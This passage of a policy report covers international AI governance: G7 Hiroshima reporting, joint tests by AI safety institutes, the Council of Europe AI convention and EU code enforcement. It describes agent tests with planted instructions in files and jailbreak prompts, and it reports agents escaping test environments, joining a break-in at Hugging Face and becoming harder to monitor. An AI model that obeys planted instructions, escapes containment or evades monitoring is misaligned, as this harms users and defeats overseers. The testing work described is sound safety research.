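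Organisations describe, in their own words, how they identify and manage risks, govern themselves and mark AI-generated content. They also describe what they disclose, what safety research they do and how their work serves wider public interests. The OECD publishes the reports so that readers can compare them, and encourages annual updates. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, listing an organisation as a participant does not endorse or certify it. The G7 therefore asked the OECD to collect answers but gave it no authority to declare them wrong.

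Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names thirteen companies that committed at the launch to report. Seven are Japanese and six are American, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Several of the Japanese firms are better known for telecommunications or online shopping than for frontier models. Nineteen organisations had reported when the OECD published the first round, according to its *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The OECD's September 2025 review covered twenty.

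The review was favourable. In its announcement, carried by Zawya as *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), the OECD said that developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many were developing "increasingly sophisticated" evaluation methods. But this was the first round, so the OECD had no earlier reports for comparison. The evidence that methods were improving came from the companies that use them, and only from those that had chosen to take part.

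The reports also cover a great deal besides safety. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* mentions tools for diagnosing tuberculosis and data centres that run on renewable energy, which don't show whether a company would hold back a dangerous model. The reporting system is most useful for comparing a company's reports from year to year. If a company describes its tests publicly one year, outsiders can see whether it repeats, changes or drops that description the next.

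The OECD launched a second version of its reporting framework on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. It said it wanted to broaden participation, particularly among small and medium-sized enterprises (OECD, 2026). That should bring in more reports, but few small firms develop frontier models, so the number of reports will be a poor measure of how much the public knows about those models. Reports received by 1 September 2026 will go into the next review, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

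### Evian

By the time the G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, they also faced the question of who could use the most advanced models at all. On the last day, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined President Trump and the other leaders (Arab News, *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI*, 2026). Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counted this as only the second time G7 leaders had met business executives in a formal session, after meeting internet companies at Deauville in 2011.

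In a joint statement, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. They said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) also reports talks on a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give other countries access to advanced American models. DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) describes access as a key topic of the summit.

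The G7 Research Group, at the University of Toronto, calculated that digital matters made up 47 per cent of the leaders' commitments in 2025. The share fell at Evian, but the group thought the substance more than compensated, citing the session with the executives. That seems generous, because although the executives made the conversation better informed, the instruction that came out of the summit was to carry out an assessment. The access scheme could matter more if governments complete it, because a government that depends on another country's permission to use a model has less freedom to impose conditions on the model's developer.

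### Ten institutes and their tests

The G7 relies on companies' descriptions of their own work, but another small group of governments has been running tests itself. After the Bletchley Park summit, several governments set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies whose technical staff evaluate advanced models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit that May. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

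The network has no founding treaty and in practice is a set of technical working groups. Their staff meet alongside conferences, often scientific ones, and divide the work. They have published three joint tests, beginning with a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the next exercise. Singapore's institute tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models whose developers have published the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, with prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards. On average, native speakers judged 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's.

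Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English score, except on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaks.

The testers also found that a prompt written for one country does not always work as a test in another. One prompt depended on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* being under copyright. Canadian staff pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a request meant to be improper was legal there.

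### Testing agents in nine languages

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. All the tools were simulated, so an agent could make a payment without moving real money.

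Some tasks asked outright for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent had to help the user without following the planted instruction. The remaining tasks were innocent requests that an agent could easily handle badly, such as sending a message to a contact when two contacts have the same name.

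Two models served as agents, a larger one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights. Human annotators marked each transcript, and two further models marked the same transcripts so that the institutes could see how far to trust automated judges. The results were poor on both counts:

| | Average result | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Larger agent, tasks passed | 46% | 33–57% |
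| Smaller agent, tasks passed | 23% | 14–35% |
| Larger judge, disagreement with humans | Not given | 15–36% |
| Smaller judge, disagreement with humans | Not given | 23–41% |

The automated judges were usually more lenient than people. They disagreed with the annotators most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

These figures are weak evidence of how safe the models were, and Seah and colleagues stress that the purpose was to improve testing methods. Each model ran only once in each language, and a difference of three tasks changes a pass rate by about two percentage points. The scoring also mixed safety with competence. An agent that could not use its tools failed some of the harmless tasks, but the same inability could stop it from following a planted instruction, which raised its score. Canada's annotators thought this had happened in Farsi, and expected the models to become less safe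 in Farsi as they got better at the language.

The United Kingdom led the cybersecurity strand, in which British, Australian and EU testers gave two other open-weight models hacking puzzles from two public collections. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use on a puzzle produced almost no extra solutions. Faults in the test were a greater concern. In one of the two collections, signs of trouble with the test environment appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A regulator using such scores to judge a model's ability would therefore have been relying on results that partly reflected faults in the test software.

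Designing a joint test gives some of the same power as drafting a treaty. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced each member's part in the three exercises and found that the institutes in the lead also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Canada, a wealthy country, also had no documented role in running models, so a lack of national wealth cannot fully explain the pattern. The records do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to do more.

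### The network without "safety"

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The new name omits the word "safety", which MLex highlighted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United Kingdom became the network's coordinator.

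The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out some basics that the members had agreed on by then. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. The members had not agreed on how much to publish when the details of a test could help someone misuse a model, or on how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and filters, rather than just the model inside it.

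They met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance at about the same time. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic scoring. Much of it is practical advice that the joint exercises had shown to be necessary. For instance, it advises evaluators to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a sample of answers, and to give a model a fair chance to show an ability before concluding that it lacks it. Separately, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to do first when time and money are short.

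### From methods to rules

Supporters of this kind of cooperation argue that shared test methods make later rules easier to write and enforce. A law that requires developers to test a model before release has to specify what counts as a test, or developers will decide for themselves. If institutes in ten jurisdictions already use the same definitions, legislators can borrow them and write a more precise rule. The institutes would also have staff who know how to check a company's results.

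The EU offers the best evidence for this. Its AI Office helps oversee the EU's rules for general-purpose models and was one of the three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The network's guidance has a footnote on the EU's code of practice, which requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. But the EU finished that code a year before the guidance appeared, so the footnote is not evidence that the network's work shaped that requirement.

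The guidance also leaves out much of what a rule on dangerous models would need. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, or the interpretation of results, and it leaves problems specific to testing agents to other documents. NAAIMES may return to some of these subjects. For now, its members have agreed on the parts of testing that governments are least likely to dispute, and they have not said what score should keep a model off the market.

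A more basic objection is that members can leave or redirect the work whenever they like. The founding mission statement referred to understanding the risks of advanced AI and minimising harm, whereas the 2026 guidance opens with building trust and supporting "confident adoption". No parliament had to approve that change. The United States did not take part in the test of agents, although Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among those at the network's meeting the same month. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the country's institute, said in February 2026 that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

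The objection is right about commitment, since nothing obliges a member to run another test or use the results. It applies less to the testing methods. All ten founders were still members in July 2026, and the cybersecurity testers of 2025 used code written by the American institute, even though the Americans did not take part. The network's guidance also builds on a draft from NIST. Evaluators outside the network can use the published methods too, and the methods would remain available if a member left. They make it easier for a government that wants a rule to write one, but they give a reluctant government no reason to do so.

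Members plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance. As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no joint test published since July 2025. Unless members run another, the joint evidence for that guidance will come from models that were already public by mid-2025.

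## The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe, better known for its work on human rights, produced the first binding treaty on AI. It is based in Strasbourg and has 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. The members' foreign ministers form its Committee of Ministers, which can create a committee, give it a mandate and adopt the treaty it writes. The summit hosts and the G7 had no such procedure for making treaties. The AI convention is number 225 in the Council's treaty series (Council of Europe, 2024), so the officials who worked on it had many earlier treaties to use as examples.

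### From a study to a treaty

Work began in 2019, when the Council asked an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal instrument on AI was feasible. CAHAI could suggest what an instrument might contain but could not negotiate one, and a favourable finding would not have obliged any government to begin negotiations.

The ministers had to take a second decision, and in 2021 they approved a successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), to draw up a legal instrument, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s Committee on AI advances its work on international instrument* quotes the mandate as "to elaborate an appropriate legal framework". That wording committed CAI to a legal text but left open what kind. When CAI's chair circulated a first draft, the word "Framework" in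 the title was still in square brackets.

The chair held the pen, with help from the Council's secretariat. Four drafts show how the text developed:

- On 30 June 2022 the chair proposed a first version, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022).
- On 6 January 2023 he replaced it with the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023), as the basis for negotiation.
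- On 7 July 2023, after a first reading, came the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), which mixed provisionally agreed wording with new proposals from the chair.
- On 18 December 2023 the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) recorded the results of a second reading, with several disputes still open.

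An early analysis, *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, expected CAI to finish by 15 November 2023. Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that observed the committee, considered even the end of that year ambitious in *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023). CAI finished in March 2024, about four months after the November date, and by mid-month the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) was with the ministers' deputies. The ministers adopted the convention on 17 May and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

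### Who took part in the drafting

Eleven non-member states and the EU joined the negotiations. According to the Council of Europe, five of the states already had observer status: Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States. The others were Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. Their delegates helped draft the text, but only the Council's 46 members sit on the committee that adopted it.

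Article 30 lets the eleven non-member states that took part sign whenever they like. Any other non-member, including China, must wait until the convention is in force and then obtain an invitation, which requires the consent of every party. The Treaty Office of the Council of Europe (2025) explains that a government normally asks for an invitation by letter, that the invitation lapses after five years, and that non-members who join must help pay for monitoring.

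The Council also counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry as actively involved, which overstates how open the process was. Civil-society observers could attend CAI's plenary sessions but not the drafting group, where governments negotiated the wording. According to a Council of Europe (2023) agenda, delegates examined Chapters I to IV of the July draft in a "Plenary Session" and then again in a "Drafting Group Session". Observers who criticised a clause in the plenary therefore could not watch governments decide what to do about it.

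The observers had anticipated the problem. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) says that, before negotiations started in January 2023, they had asked for meaningful participation. ECNL is a non-profit law centre that represented other organisations in CAI. Global Partners Digital, also an observer, used only public documents for its published comments on the revised draft.

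Closed drafting is common in diplomacy, and delegates probably find it easier to give up a position when no outsiders are present. But the published drafts contain rival versions of disputed clauses without the names of the governments behind them, so voters cannot easily tell what their own government asked for. The closed group was not responsible for every weakening of the text, because the chair had already removed the first draft's list of outright bans on certain uses of AI by 6 January 2023.

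### What parties would have to do

The convention is addressed to states. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that give effect to it, and these may vary with the severity and likelihood of harm. The word "maintain" allows a government that believes its laws are already good enough to ratify without changing them.

The convention sets out seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Each party is to implement them in a way that suits its own legal system. Some are specific, such as transparency, which includes identifying AI-generated content. Others, such as respect for human dignity, give governments little guidance on what to do.

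The duties on remedies and risk are more concrete. Suppose a city in a country that has joined the convention buys an AI system to pick out welfare claims for fraud checks. The country must have measures for identifying and reducing the risks to people's rights, and must keep applying them while the system is in use. Where appropriate, these measures must require testing before first use and again after any significant modification. If the city stops a woman's payments based on the system's output, she must be able to get enough information to contest the decision and to complain to a competent authority, but the convention does not give her the right to have a person review the decision.

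Even the duty to provide remedies applies only "to the extent remedies are required by" a party's international obligations, and must be consistent with its domestic legal system. The convention thus applies existing promises to AI more than it adds new ones. In July 2023, civil-society groups objected to restating established rights as "mere principles" in a joint statement published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital-rights organisation. Article 21 partly addresses that objection by leaving all existing rights intact, but it does not strengthen the new principles.

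Parties must also establish independent bodies to oversee compliance at home, and report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot fine governments or order them to change laws. No court is assigned to interpret the convention. The text would rate much as the Vienna ozone convention did on Abbott and colleagues' three dimensions, with high obligation but low precision and delegation.

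### The choice over private companies

If a bank used an AI system to turn down loans, a customer's protection would depend on which country she lived in. Article 3 requires parties to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and must declare how it will do so. It can either apply the duties in Chapters II to VI to companies or take "other appropriate measures".

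The first three declarations differ. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, reproduces them. Norway will apply the duties to private actors. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures without specifying them. The EU will apply the duties through its AI Act, which it passed before signing the convention. Parties may amend their declarations at any time, so a government that chose the stricter option could later switch to the looser one without leaving the treaty.

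### Security, defence and research

The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. A government therefore keeps its existing human rights obligations when an intelligence agency uses AI, but the convention adds none. According to ECNL, civil-society groups asked in July 2023 for no blanket exemption for either defence or national security.

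For frontier AI, the research exemption probably matters most. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could train a model, discover that it gives dangerous help with weapons, and keep it on a secure internal network without coming under the convention. It would be easier to argue that the convention applied if the developer tested an agent that could reach other people's computers, because such a test could interfere with their privacy. The convention leaves each party to work out who would notice such a test and who would decide whether it was covered.

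Under Article 25, parties are to exchange information on AI's significant effects on human rights. This includes risks that have arisen in the private sector and, despite the convention's research exemption, in research. But the duty is between governments, which can share only what they know, and the convention does not expressly oblige developers to tell them anything.

### How the drafts changed

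Most of this flexibility was missing from the chair's first proposal. The table follows some of the main provisions through three versions.

| Subject | June 2022 | July 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered in the same way as public bodies | Covered, with no separate rule | Each party chooses how to address them |
| Bans | Bans on social scoring and on some biometric uses by public authorities | Mechanisms for a moratorium or ban on certain uses | Parties "assess the need" for a moratorium, ban or other measures |
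| Human review | A right to human review of decisions affecting people's rights | General procedural guarantees | General procedural guarantees where the impact on rights is significant |
| Safety | Parties ensure adequate safety and security requirements | Parties take appropriate measures to ensure them | Parties promote reliability, "as appropriate" |
| Research | Covered | Exempt unless tests or other uses could interfere with rights | Exempt before release, with a similar exception for tests |
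| National security | A ground for restricting some individual safeguards | Existing national exceptions to the principles remain | Parties need not apply the convention |

In the December 2023 draft, delegates had yet to settle how the convention would apply to companies, and the text set out three options. One covered all activities that could interfere with rights, whoever carried them out. Another applied the convention fully to public authorities and asked only for "appropriate steps" on private entities. A third formally covered everyone but let parties address private risks "progressively". The final text lets each party choose between regulating companies directly and taking other measures, so governments that disagreed on this point can sign the same treaty.

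That looks very much like a concession to keep reluctant states in the negotiations, although the drafts do not record motives. The treatment of national security suggests the same. Three of the four competing versions in the December draft limited the exemption to "essential" security interests, but the final text omits "essential". The first two drafts had allowed no reservations; delegates later added a clause for federal states. These states must apply the convention to their central governments, but may only have to inform and encourage their constituent states where those have jurisdiction.

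Other provisions disappeared late. The December draft had an article on preserving health, with the environment in brackets, and another on protecting whistleblowers, but the final convention has neither. It mentions health only in the preamble, and the environment only in the preamble and an article on public consultation. The first draft had also provided for an appendix with a risk assessment method that parties would have had to use as their model, but the appendix's page read "Under development". The ministers adopted the convention without an appendix, and CAI later developed a methodology separately.

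The comparison starts from the chair's opening proposal of June 2022, which no government had accepted, and a chair may well ask for more than he expects to get. The text also became stronger in a few places. It gained requirements, absent from the first two drafts, for parties to report on what they had done, identify AI-generated content, and have systems retested after a significant change. But the provisions that would have restricted governments and companies most directly became weaker.

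### Signed but not in force

The convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The first drafts required six ratifications, including four by member states, so the negotiators made this step easier too.

By 23 October 2026 twenty states and the EU had signed, according to Overheid.nl:

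- **Council members:** Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- **Other states:** Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay

Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026, so it was not in force. The Council of Europe lists the EU as the only party, although legally the EU will not become a party until the convention takes effect.

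Some published accounts misreport the convention's ratifications. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that the convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force that November. It listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the ratifying countries. The register shows that the United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified, and France has not signed separately.

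Ratification has been slower than some hoped. At the Vilnius ceremony the Council's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, said she hoped ratifications would follow quickly, Eunews reported. The first came twenty months later, after the European Parliament had approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua (2026). In Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, said the treaty would enhance protections "once in force", but Britain had still not ratified it two years later.

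The convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force. The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. No EU country has signed separately. If that continues, the three will have to come from the Council's nineteen other members, fifteen of which have signed. Ratification by Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino would be enough. If the fourth of those ratifications arrived on 10 February 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 June. It would then be binding law, but the United States would still have no duties under it.

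### A foundation for later rules?

Critics can fairly say that the convention requires little of states and hardly touches frontier developers. Many of its duties are only to "seek to ensure" something or to act "as appropriate". It sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities and does not require developers to report incidents. The voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul were more specific about frontier models. The United States signed the convention in 2024, but by February 2026 its government was rejecting any global governance of AI, which makes early ratification unlikely. Even if it ratified, it could choose "other appropriate measures" for its companies.

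Countries outside the EU can join the convention without adopting anything like the detailed rules of the EU's AI Act. Eunews reported that Ursula von der Leyen said of the signing, "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", which is therefore an overstatement.

Supporters see the looseness as the reason so many different states could agree. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, called the freedom to adapt measures to national institutions crucial for putting the convention into practice, according to the news site Meta.mk (2026). The preamble recognises the text's "framework character" and allows for further instruments on specific issues. Governments could agree a protocol on frontier models without reopening the principles, following the pattern of the ozone talks.

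This defence accurately describes what the treaty permits, but nothing obliges anyone to take the next step. The convention sets no date for a protocol, and an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. A protocol would not need every party's acceptance, but it would bind only the states that joined it. The Conference of the Parties, which is supposed to consider additions, cannot start work until the convention is in force. The ozone negotiators had their protocol two years after the framework convention, whereas the AI convention had one ratification after the same interval.

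Other efforts have meanwhile proceeded outside the convention. In October 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) signed a cooperation agreement on human rights and AI with Microsoft, which cannot join the treaty because it is a company. The European Parliament had approved the convention but evidently did not think it was enough. Only months later, in November, it called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

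The convention may do most for people in countries with few AI rules of their own. North Macedonia plans to work with experts and civil society to compare its national law with the convention before ratifying. That could give someone in Skopje a better chance of contesting an automated decision about her benefits, but it would not affect how a company in California trains its next model.

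## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union already has binding rules for frontier developers, with a regulator that can fine companies for breaking them. It could make these rules because, unlike most international bodies, it can legislate for its members. The AI Act needed the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member governments, so no single government had a veto. Once adopted, it became law in all 27 countries without the separate ratifications that the Council of Europe's treaty still needs. It also applies to foreign companies that offer their models on the EU market.

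Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice as a separate text after the AI Act had become law. Companies do not have to sign the code, but it has legal consequences because it sets out one way to meet duties they have under the Act whether or not they sign.

### What the Act requires

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

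Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

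These duties leave a lot open, such as what counts as an adequate test, so Article 56 called for codes of practice, due by 2 May 2025, to fill in the details. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. This fallback probably helped the drafters finish, because a company that stalled the code might only have handed the drafting to the Commission. In the Conference on Disarmament, by contrast, a government can keep things as they are by stalling.

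### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Model providers had their own workshop in October. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) explains that the AI Office had appointed independent experts to lead four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it internally. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired the technical group.

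The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs held the pen. Companies, academics and civil-society groups could comment on each draft, but the experts did not need their consent to every sentence. The text went through four versions:

- On 14 November 2024 came the first draft, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). It drew on the Act, nearly 430 submissions and earlier international texts, including the G7 code, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments.
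- The second followed on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).
- In March 2025 the experts presented the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), with comments due by 30 March. The European Commission counted two commitments for all providers and sixteen on safety and security for the most advanced models.
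- The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but about three weeks before the Commission could have stepped in.

The code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, covers four main risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code took ideas from the summit texts. As under the Seoul commitments, each company writes its own safety framework and proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. But it must now justify those criteria and report to the AI Office, the regulator provided by the Act, which can question them.

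### Outside testing, from the first draft to the last

The code became more precise and also gained exceptions, as its rule on independent testing shows. Outside testers are an important check because a company has an interest in finding its own model safe enough to sell.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | Testing by qualified external evaluators, with two exceptions |
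| Possible testers | The AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" | Independent evaluators with expertise in the risk, technical skill and secure procedures |
| Time and access | An open question | Adequate access, information and computing power, with at least 20 business days for most tests |
| Nobody suitable available | No stated exception | The company may rely on its own tests but must allow for the extra uncertainty |

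The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a risk assessment or was on the market before the code appeared. The new model's scores on relevant tests must be no higher than the older model's, apart from minor differences, and the company must have no reason to expect materially greater risks. A smaller or cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship model is unlikely to.

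Suppose a company has trained a flagship model that is much better at biology than its predecessor. It advertises for outside evaluators for 20 business days and finds nobody qualified to test whether the model could help make a weapon. Under the final text, the company can still release the model based on its own tests. It has to consider how much an outside test might have changed the result, but it makes that judgement itself.

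Neither the first draft nor the final chapter attributes these changes to particular companies, governments or campaigners. The chapter's chairs, in their accompanying statement, mention only "difficult trade-offs" and feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator clearly suits industry, but that doesn't prove industry asked for it. In the first draft, Oliver and colleagues had themselves asked how the code should allow for an immature evaluation industry and how to help small companies, which may go to the AI Office for support under the final text.

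### Who signed, and what they get for it

A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty, and that the Commission and the AI Board, on which member governments sit, have confirmed the code as adequate. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign must show compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing does not make a company immune from enforcement, though, and the first draft already said that following the code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance.

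Twenty-six companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 but only 21 by September, with eight names gone and one added. None of the eight was a well-known frontier developer, so the drop is weak evidence about support among the companies that matter most to the safety chapter.

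Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the full code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the code. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories.

Amazon, Google and xAI did not sign the Paris Call of November 2026, which asks for some of the same things as the EU code, including outside testing. One likely reason they treated the two differently is that a company loses almost nothing by declining the Paris Call, but if it refuses the EU code it must still comply with the Act, without an agreed way of doing so.

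### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also describes powers to evaluate models and restrict their sale. On 11 September, after several incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could withdraw or even recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

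So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.) The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

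A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If the information is not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. Nobody has that power under the Seoul commitments or the G7 code.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the escaped agents. In one case, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

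Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, however, and had learnt of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A reporting duty does not help when a company has not noticed an incident. She said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow.

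Whether they produce results will depend partly on staffing. Before the new powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The chairs of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone, and pay high enough to compete with the leading developers for experts. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups and their supporters complained in November that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. They also want it to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market, if the companies' answers are unsatisfactory.

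### Objections and the claim to be a global standard

According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The accusation is literally wrong, since Meta was able to decline, but it is fairer as a complaint about the Act. A company can escape the Act only by keeping its models off the EU market, and the Commission has made signing the code the easier of the two ways to comply. Most of the leading developers are American, so they also carry much of the burden of rules that American voters had no part in making. However, foreign food and car makers that sell in Europe also have to follow rules their own voters did not make, and governments do not usually let imported products follow only the exporting country's safety rules.

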